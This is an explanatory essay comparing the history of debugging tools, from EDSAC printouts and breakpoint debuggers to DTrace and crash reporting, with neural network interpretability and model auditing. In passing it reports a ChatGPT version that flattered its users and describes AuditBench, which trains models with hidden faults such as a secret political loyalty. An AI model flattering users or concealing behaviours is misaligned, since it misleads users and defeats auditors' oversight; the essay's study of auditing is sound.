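# What the history of debugging tools can teach the design of interpretability tools

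## What is being compared when a neural network is treated like a program?

Debugging means finding out why a computer program goes wrong and fixing it. The word "bug" for a fault is older than computers (Thomas Edison complained of bugs in his inventions in 1878), and by the early 1950s programmers were writing about debugging in conference papers. Early programmers worked from printouts of the machine's memory. Later tools let them watch their code run, and still later tools recorded what a system did in daily use, so that people who had not written a program could find out what had gone wrong.

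Interpretability is a much younger field than debugging, but has a similar purpose. Its researchers look inside neural networks, the systems behind chatbots and most other current AI, and try to work out how they produce their answers. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of mechanistic interpretability, the field's best-known branch, defines it as studying a network's inner computations and translating them into algorithms that people can understand. So far, mostly specialists can use the field's tools. Seventy years of debugging might suggest ways to make them usable by more people, if a network is enough like a program for the lessons to apply.

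### Programs, memory and bugs

A programmer writes source code, which is text in a programming language, full of names that mean something to a person. A program that prints invoices might contain this line:

`total = price * quantity`

A processor cannot run that text. A compiler, which is itself a program, translates it into machine code, a string of numbers that stand for very simple instructions. The translated file is the program's binary.

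The three names in the line are variables, and once the program runs, each is only a place in memory. Memory is a long row of numbered cells, and a cell's number is its address. Suppose the compiler has put the price at address 1000, the quantity at 1004 and the total at 1008. For a customer who buys three items at 5 euros each, the program fetches the number at 1000, multiplies it by the number at 1004 and puts the result at 1008. Afterwards the three cells hold 5, 3 and 15.

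Suppose the programmer typed a plus sign by mistake. Cell 1008 then holds 8, and the customer pays too little. This is a bug because the program does what its text says, but the text isn't what the programmer meant. Anyone who can read the source line and knows what an invoice is will spot the mistake. Someone who can see only the memory will find an 8 at address 1008 and have no reason to think it odd, unless the compiler also left debug information, the records that link addresses to names and source lines.

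### Networks, weights and activations

A neural network also turns numbers into other numbers by arithmetic. In a language model, software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies and adds to produce a new list for each token. The multipliers are the network's weights, which make up nearly all of its parameters. A neuron is a unit in a layer that produces one number in the new list. The whole list a layer computes for one token is an activation.

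Suppose a layer with three neurons receives the token "tea" as the list (0.4, 1.0). The first neuron has the weights 2 and −1, so it computes 2 × 0.4 − 1 × 1.0 = −0.2, and since many networks replace negative results with zero, it passes on 0. The second has the weights 1 and 0.5 and gives 0.9. The third has the weights −1 and 2 and gives 1.6. The layer's activation is therefore (0, 0.9, 1.6). In a real model, the lists have thousands of numbers and there are dozens of layers, some of which also carry information from one token to another. The final output is a score for every token that might come next. The weights stay the same from one prompt to the next while the activations change, much as a program's machine code stays the same while the contents of memory change.

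The main difference is where the weights come from. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* explains that researchers start with random values, give the model a huge amount of text and have it predict the next word trillions of times. After each attempt, a separate algorithm adjusts the parameters to make the right answer slightly more likely, so nobody picks the values. Dario Amodei, co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that a delivery app lets a customer tip the driver because a person programmed that in, whereas AI models are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his colleague Chris Olah. A trained network therefore has no source code. The nearest equivalent is the training script, which describes how to train the model but not the model that results.

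The people who hold the model can read every parameter and record every activation, which is more than most neuroscientists could hope for with a brain. But these numbers don't amount to an explanation, as Quanta Magazine notes, and they are little help in predicting what the model will do with a new prompt. People who maintain neural networks often fall back on simple methods from ordinary programming. In interviews for *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025), some practitioners described using commercial tracking tools, but others relied on print statements (lines that make a program print a value as it runs), logs and small tests. One had written scripts that put the details of every failure into a table.

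### Olah's table

The comparison between networks and programs has a definite source. In June 2022 Chris Olah, one of the first researchers to attempt a systematic account of what goes on inside networks, published a short informal essay on it. Olah, in *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, compares the study of networks with reverse engineering, the practice of taking a finished binary and working out what it does without its source code. He sets out the correspondences like this:

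| Regular computer programs | Neural networks |
|---|---|
| Reverse engineering | Mechanistic interpretability |
| Program binary | Network parameters |
| Virtual machine, processor or interpreter | Network architecture |
| Program state or memory | Layer representation or activations |
| Variable or memory location | Neuron or feature direction |

In the toy examples, the weights 2 and −1 correspond to the machine code, and the activation (0, 0.9, 1.6) corresponds to the three memory cells. The architecture is the fixed scheme of layers that determines how the network uses its weights, as a processor determines how a computer executes instructions.

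A feature, in the last row, is a property of the input or of the model's processing that the network represents, such as a word being plural. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so features and neurons don't match one to one. The blog essay *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity* gives a made-up case in which two neurons encode five concepts. When neuron A is at 0.5 and neuron B is at 0, that means "dog"; when A is at 1 and B is at 0.5, it means "apple". Neuron A is active for both, so looking at A alone tells an observer little. Each concept corresponds to a combination of activations, which is a direction in the space of possible activations. Researchers use the term superposition for the idea that networks use such combinations to represent more features than they have neurons.

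Olah uses the table to argue that finding the variables is "the central task" of the field. A prompt of only ten tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 50,000, can take about 10<sup>47</sup> forms, so nobody will understand a language model by trying its inputs one after another. Programs can also have too many possible inputs to try, but people can understand them because the code is a short description of what happens on all those inputs. A network's parameters are a finite description too, but a description is only useful to someone who knows what its terms refer to. A reader can't make sense of `y = x + 5` without knowing what x and y are. Similarly, a weight only fixes how one activation affects the next, so it can't be understood until both activations are. Since an activation is a list of thousands of numbers, it has to be divided into pieces that make sense separately, as memory is divided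 into variables.

Olah thinks researchers should look for a neural network's equivalent of variables before looking for modules, even though programmers cope with complexity by splitting code into modules. He argues that modules make a program easier to understand, but that it can't be understood at all without variables. He finds the idea of a program whose memory doesn't divide into meaningful variables "terrifying", whereas one written as a single giant function would just be unpleasant to read.

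That seems right about programs. For networks, it depends on an assumption, which Olah identifies as one, that a network works by operating on separate, meaningful features. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) criticizes the usual way of looking for these features, which is to break up activations. Such methods describe the network with simpler functions that differ in form from its own, so it is hard to relate the description to the weights that do the computing, or to make a precise repair by editing them. The paper breaks up the parameters instead, which in terms of the table means starting with the instructions rather than the memory. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Olah also holds that variables get their meaning from the operations that use them.

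Newer work on the last row is encouraging. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Cammarata's working hypothesis in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* is that most neurons have one main job. If they are right, a network's memory layout is much tidier than Olah feared in 2022.

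### Reverse engineering is harder than debugging

Olah compares interpretability to reverse engineering somebody else's binary. The programmer with the faulty invoice, who is debugging their own program, has the source, the names and a clear idea of what the total should have been, but the reverse engineer has none of these. Olah points out that the reverse engineer must also decide which stretches of memory belong together as one variable before naming it. He concludes that interpretability should be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large and complicated program.

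Reverse engineering a neural network is arguably harder than reverse engineering a binary. A person usually wrote the source code behind a binary, so the reverse engineer knows that there were variables to recover. Nobody wrote source code for what a network learns, so interpretability researchers lack that assurance. This matters for any lesson from the history of debugging, because a tool that displays names is fairly easy to build when a compiler already has the names and only needs to keep them. Interpretability researchers have to discover the names before any tool can display them, and they may get them wrong.

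Debugging, however, requires less understanding than reverse engineering. A programmer who fixes the plus sign does not need to understand the rest of the invoicing program. Two leading teams have recently moved towards this narrower kind of work. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Smith and colleagues reported in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to solving particular safety problems. A year later, in *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar shift at Anthropic, partly because the company increasingly needs to find the root causes of specific incidents in which its models misbehaved. This is effectively debugging, and the company Goodfire uses that term. In *on optimism for interpretability*, it calls for the equivalent of debuggers and of stack traces, which list the chain of calls a program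 was executing when it failed. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has an interest in the demand for them, but its example is fair. Before OpenAI released a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, expert testers had flagged that the model felt "off", but they had no good way to investigate further.

### Who needs to check a model, and for what

Following up a suspicion like that systematically is called an audit. The word has a broad sense and a narrow one. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) use the broad sense in *Frontier AI Auditing*, where a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and gives assurance that they are accurate or meet a standard. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, look only at the model, and define alignment auditing as investigating AI systems for hidden or unintended behaviours. They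 train each model to have a secret fault, such as a hidden political loyalty, let an investigator question and inspect the model, and score the investigator's final guesses. The narrow sense is the one comparable to debugging, so here an audit means a systematic check for faults in a model, whether suspected or unknown, that ends in a reported finding.

Many people with a reason to run such a check, or to rely on one, have no training in interpretability. These non-specialists want to know different things. For example, a hospital might use a language model to summarise patients' records, and some summaries might leave out a drug allergy.

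The software engineer who built the summary tool needs to know whether the fault is in the hospital's code, the instructions to the model or the model itself, and what in a record triggers it. *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (2025) lists this kind of troubleshooting among engineers' main uses for explanations. Of the four people in this example, the engineer is most like a programmer using a debugger.

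The doctor is a domain expert, which *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024) describes as someone who knows the field of application well but knows hardly anything about AI. Liao and Varshney (2021), in *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)*, also use the example of a doctor, who wants an overview of a risk-assessment system when starting to use it and its reasoning about a particular patient when treating that patient. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (2022) adds that domain experts want explanations in the terms of their domain. It would help the doctor to learn that the model treats a childhood reaction to penicillin as a closed matter, but a list of active neurons would not help.

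A single case is less useful to a regulator, who has to find out how often summaries omit allergies, whether this happens more with some patients than others, and whether the vendor's assurances are true. The regulator also needs evidence that will stand up when the vendor disputes it. According to *Beware of "Explanations" of AI*, such demands for formality can conflict with the simplicity users look for.

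The patient is the ordinary user here, or at least the person affected by the result. *A Scoresheet for Explainable AI* (2025) cites the IEEE P7001 transparency standard, which suggests that end users might want plain answers to "why did you do that?" and "what would you do if ...?". A patient might also want grounds for a complaint.

These groups overlap. A doctor can sit on a regulator's panel, and the *Scoresheet* cites interviews that cast doubt on the idea that stakeholders fall into clearly separate kinds. When choosing a tool for someone, it is more useful to know what they need to find out than to know their job title.

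Not everyone thinks all these people should look inside models. Brundage and colleagues argue that the public would do better to rely on the conclusions of independent auditors, because many of the relevant details are confidential and take expert judgement to interpret. This argument is strong for the patient but weaker for the others. Even the proposed auditors, with expertise in AI evaluation, safety, security and governance, would not necessarily be interpretability researchers, so they would need tools they can use.

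Whether such tools are possible is largely untested. *PatchLens* (2026) observes that existing tools for mechanistic interpretability are built for people with technical expertise, that non-experts have mostly encountered the field through guided demonstrations on fixed examples, and that nearly all the evidence about how people read interpretability output comes from other, older methods. Debugging has a much longer history, which includes several design moves, meaning changes in how a tool presents or collects information that alter who can use it. One question is which of these moves have counterparts for neural networks that help people find faults they would otherwise have missed. The other is where a network differs so much from a program that the comparison misleads designers.

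## How did debugging get from memory dumps to debuggers that show the source code?

The first people to program electronic computers expected their programs to work more or less immediately. In *The Discovery of Debugging*, Cox (2008) describes how they learned otherwise at Cambridge, where Maurice Wilkes's group had built the EDSAC, one of the first computers to keep its program in memory. The second program the group ran, on 7 May 1949, was meant to print prime numbers, but it was wrong. A correct version ran two days later. By June, Wilkes had realised that he would spend a good part of the rest of his life finding errors in his own programs.

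One of his early programs, for an equation that explains rainbows, had 20 mistakes in 126 lines, according to Dr. Dobb's Journal (1999). Some were punching errors, such as a V instead of a U. *The Airy Tape* (Campbell-Kelly, 1990) describes a paper tape of the uncorrected program that turned up decades later. One of the program's bugs, a low-precision number where it needed a high-precision one, went unexplained for 41 years.

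### Printouts on the EDSAC

In 1951 Stanley Gill, a member of Wilkes's group, published the earliest detailed paper on programming errors. An EDSAC program was a series of orders, single instructions such as "add the number at this address". In the 1957 edition of their textbook, *The Preparation of Programs for an Electronic Digital Computer*, Wilkes, Wheeler and Gill advise against the obvious way to find a mistake, which was to press a button that made the machine carry out one order at a time and watch the numbers change on a display. This was very slow, and the display showed numbers in binary. They preferred to let the machine run and have it print something that the programmer could study later, away from the machine.

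The simplest such method was the post-mortem. When a program stopped, the operator fed in a second, small program that printed part of the memory. One version printed only the cells that had changed since the program started, so there was less to read.

A post-mortem showed the memory only as it was at the end. To find out what had happened earlier, a programmer could use a check-point routine, which overwrote chosen orders in the program with jumps to itself. Each time the program reached one of these jumps, the routine printed a symbol or some numbers and then resumed the program. In the textbook's example, a program calculates π by adding up the values of a function at six points. The routine prints Q when the main calculation starts, A whenever the program works out the function and D whenever it divides. The output is `QADADADADADAD`, followed by the digits of π. If there were only five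 pairs of A and D, the programmer would know that the program had missed a point, and if the letters stopped after an A, that it had failed before reaching the next division.

Other routines produced a full trace by carrying out the program's orders themselves and printing the letter of each one. These were powerful but slow, and they wasted a lot of time printing if the mistake came late in a long run. One variant kept only the most recent jumps in memory, perhaps the last twenty, and printed them after the machine stopped.

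With these routines, programmers no longer had to sit at the machine reading binary. They still had to know the order code and remember what they had put in each part of the memory, so in practice only the person who had written a program could diagnose it. Wilkes and colleagues warned that the simplest tools would become the most popular, and that a good method could fail because it was awkward to apply. It even mattered how quickly an operator under pressure could find the right tape.

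Post-mortems developed into the core dump, named after the magnetic cores that most computers used as memory from the 1950s to the 1970s. When a program crashed, the system printed all of its memory in columns of octal or hexadecimal numbers (base 8 or base 16). Computer time was expensive compared with programmers' time, so it made sense for a programmer to spend a day studying the printout while somebody else used the machine. But to understand it, the programmer had to know how the program laid out its data.

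### FLIT, DDT and the breakpoint

The TX-0 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) began as a machine for testing transistors and memory, but from 1958 staff and students could book time on it and sit at the controls. *Interactive Programming*, a history of this way of working, contrasts the TX-0 with the EDSAC and with MIT's earlier Whirlwind computer, whose users programmed away from the machine and debugged mostly from long printouts.

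In 1959 Jack Dennis and Thomas Stockham wrote a debugger called FLIT for the TX-0. By then programmers wrote in assembly language, in which each line stands for one machine instruction but can use names instead of numbers. An assembler replaced the names with addresses and built a symbol table, which listed the address for each name. In a talk that The Computer Museum (1984) published, Dennis explains that users could load this table into FLIT and then use the names from their program. For the invoicing program, a user could ask for `total` instead of address 1008.

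The table took almost no extra work to make, since the assembler needed it anyway. But the table and FLIT both took up room in a machine with only 4,096 words of memory. To debug a larger program, Dennis had to write a smaller version of FLIT, called MicroFLIT, that would fit in memory alongside the program.

FLIT also had breakpoints, which are chosen places where the running program stops so that its user can look at its state and decide whether to go on. The EDSAC already had an order that stopped the machine if someone had pressed a certain key, but the programmer had to write it into the program beforehand. A FLIT user could put a breakpoint into a finished program. The technique is close to the EDSAC's check-point routine, except that control passes to a person at a keyboard. In a modern debugger it goes like this:

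1. The debugger works out the address of the instruction where the program should stop, and saves a copy of that instruction.
2. It writes a trap in its place. This is a special instruction that makes the processor suspend the program and hand control to the operating system, which notifies the debugger. On Intel processors it is a single byte, CC in hexadecimal.
3. The program runs at its normal speed until it reaches the trap. The user can then read memory or change it.
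4. To continue, the debugger puts the original instruction back, has the processor carry out that one instruction, writes the trap in again for next time and lets the program go.

Users of early debuggers had to avoid setting some breakpoints that would disrupt their programs. Digital Equipment Corporation's (DEC) manual for the debugger on its PDP-8, a small computer, forbids breakpoints on certain floating-point instructions that follow a jump to a subroutine. The subroutine read those instructions as its arguments, so a breakpoint there would have corrupted its input. The user therefore had to know which memory cells the processor executed directly and which ones a subroutine read.

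FLIT's successor was DDT, which appeared in 1961 on DEC's PDP-1 and was named after a stronger insecticide. Lampson (1966) described a system at Berkeley that let a programmer repair the running binary and automatically made the same change in the symbolic text. He reported that programs took much less effort to write and debug this way than with conventional techniques. Users of all these tools could forget numerical addresses and instruction codes, but they still had to think in single machine instructions.

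*Debugging Computer Programs*, a 1972 survey, observes that active tools such as breakpoints require some idea in advance of where the error is, while passive tools such as post-mortem dumps do not. A programmer who doesn't know where to stop a program may therefore do better with a dump.

### One crash, seen three ways

In a language such as C or Pascal, one line can become many machine instructions, so a list of names and addresses is no longer enough to match the machine code to its source. The Unix debugger adb worked at the level of assembly language, but a later one, sdb, could work with lines of C. Mark Linton wrote another debugger, dbx, in the 1980s as his master's thesis at Berkeley. *Debugging with dbx* (Tuthill and Dunlap, 1986) introduces it with a small program written to crash.

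The program counts from 1 to 10. At each step it prints a goodbye message and calls a function named `dumpcore`, passing it the count under the name `lim`. These are the two lines of the function that matter:

```
21    if (lim >= LIMIT)
22        *ip = lim;
```

`LIMIT` is 5, and `ip` is a pointer, a variable that holds the address of another piece of memory. Line 22 puts the value of `lim` in the cell that `ip` points to. But the program never gives `ip` an address, so it holds zero and the program tries to write to address zero. Most machines forbid this and stop the program. (Unix on the VAX, a popular computer of the time, allowed it, so there the mistake could have passed unnoticed.)

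Someone with only a hexadecimal dump might see the following. The addresses are invented, but the instruction codes are real ones for the Motorola 68000 processor, which many Unix workstations used.

```
program counter  000080a6
register a0      00000000
register a6      0efffa00

000080a0  20790002 0a3020ae 00084e5e 4e754e71
00020a30  00000000 00000000 00000000 00000000
0efffa00  0efffa10 00008076 00000005 00000005
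```

The program counter holds the address of the instruction that failed. An expert can count along the first row of memory to that address, find the code `20ae 0008`, and recognise it as an instruction to copy a number to the address in register a0. Since a0 holds zero, the program tried to write to address zero. The previous instruction had loaded a0 from address 00020a30. The dump shows the fault, but a reader has to know the processor's instruction codes to find it, and then work out which variable in the program is stored at 00020a30.

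With a simple symbol table that lists functions and global variables, a debugger can do part of this work:

```
stopped at    dumpcore+0x14
called from   main+0x36
ip            0
```

This is much better because the failing function and the suspicious variable now have names. But `dumpcore+0x14` means 20 bytes into the function's machine code, so the user has to read the instructions to find out which source line that is. The two 5s in the last row of the dump still have no names, because the table doesn't include variables that exist only while a function is running.

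In dbx, the user types `where` and gets a list of the functions that were active, starting with this one:

```
dumpcore.dumpcore(lim = 5), line 22 in "dumpcore.c"
```

The next entry shows that line 11 of the main program made the call. The user can list the function's source code, notice `*ip`, and type `print ip`, which prints `(nil)`, meaning that the pointer is empty. The user has to be able to read C and know what an empty pointer is, but doesn't need to know anything about the 68000. dbx doesn't show why `ip` is empty, and Tuthill and Dunlap point out that there is no obvious fix, because the program contains no variable that `ip` was meant to point to.

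A breakpoint also confirms the diagnosis. The command `stop at 10 if (i == 5)` stops the program at line 10 only when the counter `i` is 5. A debugger can do this by putting a trap at line 10, reading `i` each time the program gets there, and resuming the program the first four times. The user then steps forward a line at a time and sees the program fail at line 22. To test quickly whether that value triggers the crash, the user can also set `i` to 5 by hand on the first pass, and the program crashes in the same way.

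### How a debugger gets from an address to a line of source

All the extra facts in the third view come from debug information, which the compiler writes when the programmer asks for it. For dbx, that meant compiling with the option `-g`. One part of it is a line table, which gives the address where the machine code for each line begins. For the invented addresses above, it would include these rows:

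| Code starts at | Source line |
|---|---|
| 00008096 | 21 |
| 000080a0 | 22 |
| 000080aa | 23 |

The program stopped at 000080a6. The debugger finds the last row with an address at or before that one, which gives line 22. It then finds the function's name, `dumpcore`, in a similar list of where each function begins and ends.

Finding `lim` takes another step, because it has no fixed address. Whenever a program calls a function, it sets aside a new area of memory, called a frame, for that function's variables. The debug information therefore records that `lim` is an integer stored 8 bytes past the base of the frame. Register a6 holds the base, 0efffa00. Adding 8 gives 0efffa08, where the dump has 00000005. The same four bytes could also be text or part of a larger number, but because the debug information lists `lim` as an integer, the debugger prints `lim = 5`.

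A debugger can also use the frame to find the caller. The frame's first entry, 0efffa10, is the base of the main program's frame, and its second, 00008076, is the function's return address. The line table maps that address to line 11. Another rule places `i` 4 bytes before the base of the main program's frame, where the dump shows the other 5. The debugger lists all the active functions by repeating this process until it runs out of frames.

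Compilers and debuggers have to agree on a format for these rules. In stabs, an early format used on Unix, each record is a short string attached to the symbol table. The record for `lim` might be `lim:p1` with the number 8 beside it. The `p` stands for parameter, the 1 refers to an earlier record that defines the type, and the 8 is the distance from the base of the frame. DWARF, developed by Bell Labs in the late 1980s and now standard on Linux, arranges its records as a tree in which a source file contains functions, a function contains variables, and each variable refers to its type. This structure can describe many languages, so one debugger can work with all of them.

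With these records, a programmer could diagnose a crash in a colleague's program on a processor whose instructions they had never learned. Tuthill and Dunlap call dbx "vastly superior" to adb and say it contributes much more to productivity, but they give no measurements. They concede that adb was still better for arbitrary binaries because dbx needs the right symbol tables. Developers often strip these tables from finished programs, leaving the user in the same position as Olah's reverse engineer, with something close to the first view.

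### When the compiler has rearranged the program

The description so far assumes that each variable has one place in memory and each line has its own stretch of machine code, which is roughly true when a compiler translates a program as simply as it can. But most software people use has gone through an optimising compiler, which may rearrange the program in any way that leaves its results the same. This makes debug information harder to write and more likely to be wrong.

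The invoicing program might run the line `total = price * quantity`, print the total and never use it again. An optimising compiler would then probably keep the total in a processor register, never write it to address 1008, and reuse the register after the total is printed. A debugger that looked at address 1008 would show a meaningless number. DWARF therefore lets a variable have a list of locations, each valid for a certain range of instructions. The list might give a particular register for `total` for twelve instructions and no location after that. If the user asks for `total` later, the widely used debugger GDB prints `<optimized out>`.

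The compiler may move code too, so that the program starts line 12 before it has finished line 10. A programmer who steps through the program then sees the current line jump back and forth. The compiler may also copy the body of a short function such as `dumpcore` into the place that calls it. The program then never makes the call, so there is no frame for the function. DWARF can record where the copied instructions came from, so a debugger can still list `dumpcore` as if the call had happened.

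`<optimized out>` is annoying, but the programmer at least knows that the value is missing. It is worse when the compiler fails to update its record of a variable while optimizing the code. The debugger follows the outdated record and prints a plausible number, with no sign that it is wrong. A programmer who suspects this has to go back to reading machine instructions, which source-level debugging had made unnecessary.

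The usual remedy is to recompile the program without optimisation and debug that version. This works well for an ordinary mistake like the plus sign in the invoicing program, but less well for faults that depend on timing or on leftover values in memory, because these may vanish in the new version. Some compilers have an intermediate setting, such as GCC's `-Og`, which leaves out many of the optimisations that interfere with debugging.

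### Recording a failure once

A breakpoint debugger runs a program forwards, but programmers usually look for the cause of a failure by working backwards from it. A programmer who steps one line too far has to restart the program. If the fault occurs once in a thousand runs, restarting may not reproduce it.

Record-and-replay debugging solves this by saving enough about one run to repeat it exactly. The idea is fairly old, but O'Callahan, Jones and colleagues explain in *Engineering Record And Replay For Deployability* (2017) that earlier systems were awkward to install. Some needed a modified operating system, and others had to record an entire virtual machine. Their tool, rr, began at Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, and works with ordinary Linux programs on ordinary Intel processors.

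rr relies on the fact that a processor given the same starting state and the same inputs will nearly always do the same thing. It therefore needs to save only what comes in from outside the program, not every step. Most of this arrives when the program requests something from the operating system, such as the contents of a file or the time of day. rr saves each result during recording. During replay, it puts the saved result into memory at the same point instead of opening the file again.

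rr has to deliver events the program did not request, such as a signal from another program, at exactly the same point in the replay as in the recording. It identifies that point by the contents of the registers and the number of conditional branches executed (places where the program can take either of two paths). O'Callahan and colleagues used the branch count because they found it reliable on Intel processors. The processor's instruction count is unreliable, partly because it includes some instructions twice if they have to wait for memory and start over.

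Once a debugger can repeat a run exactly, it can appear to go backwards by returning to a saved checkpoint and replaying forwards to just before the place where the user was. In the `dumpcore` example, a programmer could start at the crash and search in reverse for the last instruction that changed `ip`. The debugger would reach the beginning without finding one, which would show that nothing ever set `ip`. The old trade-off between breakpoints and dumps mostly disappears, since a programmer who guesses wrong about where to stop can just replay the run.

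A program can carry on several strands of work at once, called threads, but rr runs only one thread at a time. Recording and replay took less than twice the normal time for programs that do little in parallel, including Firefox's tests, but highly parallel programs slow down a lot. Some bugs can't occur under rr because they arise only when changes to memory reach different processor cores in different orders.

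Even so, developers of large programs such as Firefox, Chromium and LibreOffice were using rr daily by 2017, and it remains useful for faults that are hard to repeat. *OmniLink* (2026) presents a tool that checks whether programs with many simultaneous operations follow their specifications. It runs them with a lot of deliberate randomness, so a failure might never happen the same way twice. The tool therefore has rr record every run. When a check fails, the developers set a breakpoint that stops the replay only at the timestamp of the suspicious operation. They can then examine anything in the program, including details missing from their own log. This worked on every system they evaluated, except for the memory-order bugs that rr cannot reproduce.

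A person can diagnose a recorded failure without knowing how to reproduce it or having been there when it happened, as long as they have the source code and someone was recording at the time. On busy servers, which can't tolerate a large slowdown, engineers came to rely on methods with less overhead, such as the tracing tool DTrace.

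## How did tracing let people diagnose systems they had not written?

Stopping a program at a breakpoint is harmless when the programmer is its only user, but on a server handling orders for a thousand customers, it halts every order. If the program works together with others, they keep sending it requests, time out and report failures. The programmer then has to separate the original fault from the ones the debugger caused.

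Memory dumps don't help much either, because many faults never stop the program. In *The Hurricane's Butterfly*, Bryan Cantrill (2018), an engineer who worked on operating systems at Sun Microsystems, points out that a crash at least leaves a core dump, while a system that fails without crashing keeps running and often destroys the evidence. A server that has merely become slow is a typical case. Its operators could crash it on purpose to get a dump, but they would lose the service, and a single snapshot of memory shows little about why the last hour was slow.

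Many companies have also split their large programs into small services that run on separate machines and send each other requests. According to O'Reilly's *What Is Observability?*, a book chapter, one customer's request may make 20 to 30 hops between services, and engineers can no longer step through all of it with a debugger. Often the hardest part of debugging such a system is finding which service contains the faulty code, and that service may belong to another team.

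### What logs can and cannot do

The oldest alternative to stopping a program is to have it write messages as it runs. A log is a file of such messages, each with the time at which the program wrote it. The faulty invoicing program might have produced this line:

`09:14:02 invoice 4417: price 5, quantity 3, total 8`

A clerk who has never seen the source code could spot the mistake in this line of the trace. The program didn't have to stop to record the line, and people can still read it next week.

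But the line exists only because a programmer decided beforehand to print those three numbers. If the log leaves out the quantity needed to diagnose a fault, somebody has to change the program, restart it and wait for the fault to happen again. Log lines also tend to lack context, such as which part of the program called the code that wrote them. OpenTelemetry's *Observability primer*, a guide from an open project for collecting data about running software, gives this as the reason logs aren't enough for following a program's execution. On a busy server, lines from hundreds of orders are mixed together. When an order passes through several machines, each machine has its own log, and the logs may contain nothing that connects the lines for that order.

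### Adding measurements to a running system

DTrace, a tool for Sun's Solaris operating system, let people wait until a problem appeared before choosing what to record. *Dynamic Instrumentation of Production Systems* (Cantrill, Shapiro and Leventhal, 2004) explains that the people investigating slow systems were increasingly those who had assembled them from ready-made parts, while most tools were still meant for the parts' developers.

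A DTrace probe is a place in the software where a user can switch on a measurement without restarting anything. Even a small Solaris machine had about 30,000 of them in the kernel, the core of the operating system, mostly at the beginnings and ends of functions. While a probe is off, the processor runs the ordinary code there, so there is no slowdown. When a user switches it on, DTrace replaces an instruction there. On Intel-type processors, the replacement is a trap, much like the one a debugger uses for a breakpoint, but it runs a short script instead of waiting for a person. DTrace then does what the replaced instruction would have done, and the program continues.

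No company would allow tracing on a server its customers depend on if a badly written script could bring the server down. *DTrace Safety* (2005) therefore calls safety DTrace's most fundamental principle. Scripts can't contain loops, so they can't run forever, and they can't write to the kernel's memory. If a script tries to read an address that doesn't exist, DTrace stops that piece of work and reports an error. If DTrace runs out of room for data, it reports how many records it lost. These reports are an improvement on a debugger that prints a wrong value from an optimised program without warning.

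Safety also determines whether outsiders get access to a system. Willison (2021) quotes Brendan Gregg, a performance specialist who used to visit companies as a consultant. Gregg could help much faster if companies let him use their live servers. To earn their trust, he promised to start with only tools that "looked but didn't touch".

Users write their questions in a small language called D. This script counts how often each program asks the operating system to write data:

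```
syscall::write:entry
{
    @counts[execname] = count();
}
```

The first line selects the DTrace probe at the point where a write request enters the operating system. `execname` is the name of the program that made the request, and `@counts` is a table with one row per program. In an example run, the file-printing program `cat` made 4 requests and `sshd`, which handles remote logins, made 1,996. To find out more about `sshd`, the user can add the condition `/execname == "sshd"/` and have the script sort the requests by size.

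DTrace adds to the counts as the events happen, so it doesn't need to store a record of every write and process them all later. On a machine with several processors, each keeps its own running result, and DTrace combines these at the end. This works for any function *f* where summarising the parts and then summarising the summaries gives the same answer as summarising everything at once:

*f*(*f*(A) ∪ *f*(B)) = *f*(A ∪ B)

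The maximum has this property, but the median does not. If one processor recorded the values 1, 2 and 9 and another recorded 3, 4 and 5, their maxima are 9 and 5, and the larger is the maximum of all six values. Their medians are 2 and 4, and the median of those is 3, but the median of all six values is 3.5.

Sometimes nobody can tell whether an event is interesting until later, for instance when one request in a thousand fails. In these cases, a script can record the details of each request, then keep them if the request fails and discard them if it succeeds.

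Cantrill and colleagues give an example from a Sun server in Colorado that about 170 people shared, and which was often sluggish. A standard monitoring tool showed an unusual number of cross-calls, in which one processor has another run a function, but not which program was causing them. The engineers found out with a series of short scripts:

1. They counted cross-calls by program. Nearly all those that came from applications were due to Xsun, the program that draws a user's screen.
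2. They counted Xsun's cross-calls by the type of request it was making to the operating system. It was releasing memory thousands of times a second.
3. Since a program can only release memory it has obtained, they counted requests for memory from each running copy of Xsun. Six of the 170 copies made most of them.
4. They listed the functions that were active at those moments. Xsun was creating images in memory.
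5. They counted which program Xsun woke up right after each request for memory, on the assumption that this was the program that had wanted the image. A stock ticker came up 6,399 times, and the next program on the list 549 times.

Another script showed that the ticker was creating and destroying a drawing object every 10 milliseconds. Six people were running it. When the engineers stopped all six, cross-calls fell by 64% and the time the processors spent on ordinary programs fell by 37%. The tickers did hardly any work themselves but caused a lot elsewhere, so a tool that examined one program at a time would have shown nothing wrong with them.

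This is a single case, chosen by the tool's makers, who were experts. The fifth step required them to know how Xsun handles requests. But they were diagnosing a program they had no reason to suspect when they started. They also tried to reduce how much other users needed to know. A DTrace probe at the start of a kernel function is only useful to someone who knows what the function does, so they added more than 150 probes at points that represent recognisable events. For the fifth step, a user could select `wakeup` without knowing that the kernel function is called `sleepq_unlink`.

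### Crash reports from people who cannot program

A DTrace user has to think of a question and write a script, but Microsoft found a way to get useful evidence from people who could do neither. By the late 1990s, tens of millions of computers ran Windows and Office, and programmers could no longer read error reports one by one. *Debugging in the (Very) Large* (Glerum, Kinshumann and colleagues, 2009) describes Windows Error Reporting, which Microsoft introduced in 1999 and which ran on about a billion computers ten years later.

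When a program crashes, Windows makes a label from the program's name and version, the component that failed and the position of the failing instruction within it. If the user agrees to send a report, the computer sends the label to a server, which adds one to the count for that label. Reports with the same label form a bucket, a group that probably shares a cause. For more than 90% of reports, Microsoft already has enough data about the bucket. Otherwise the server requests a minidump, a small extract from memory that includes the list of active functions.

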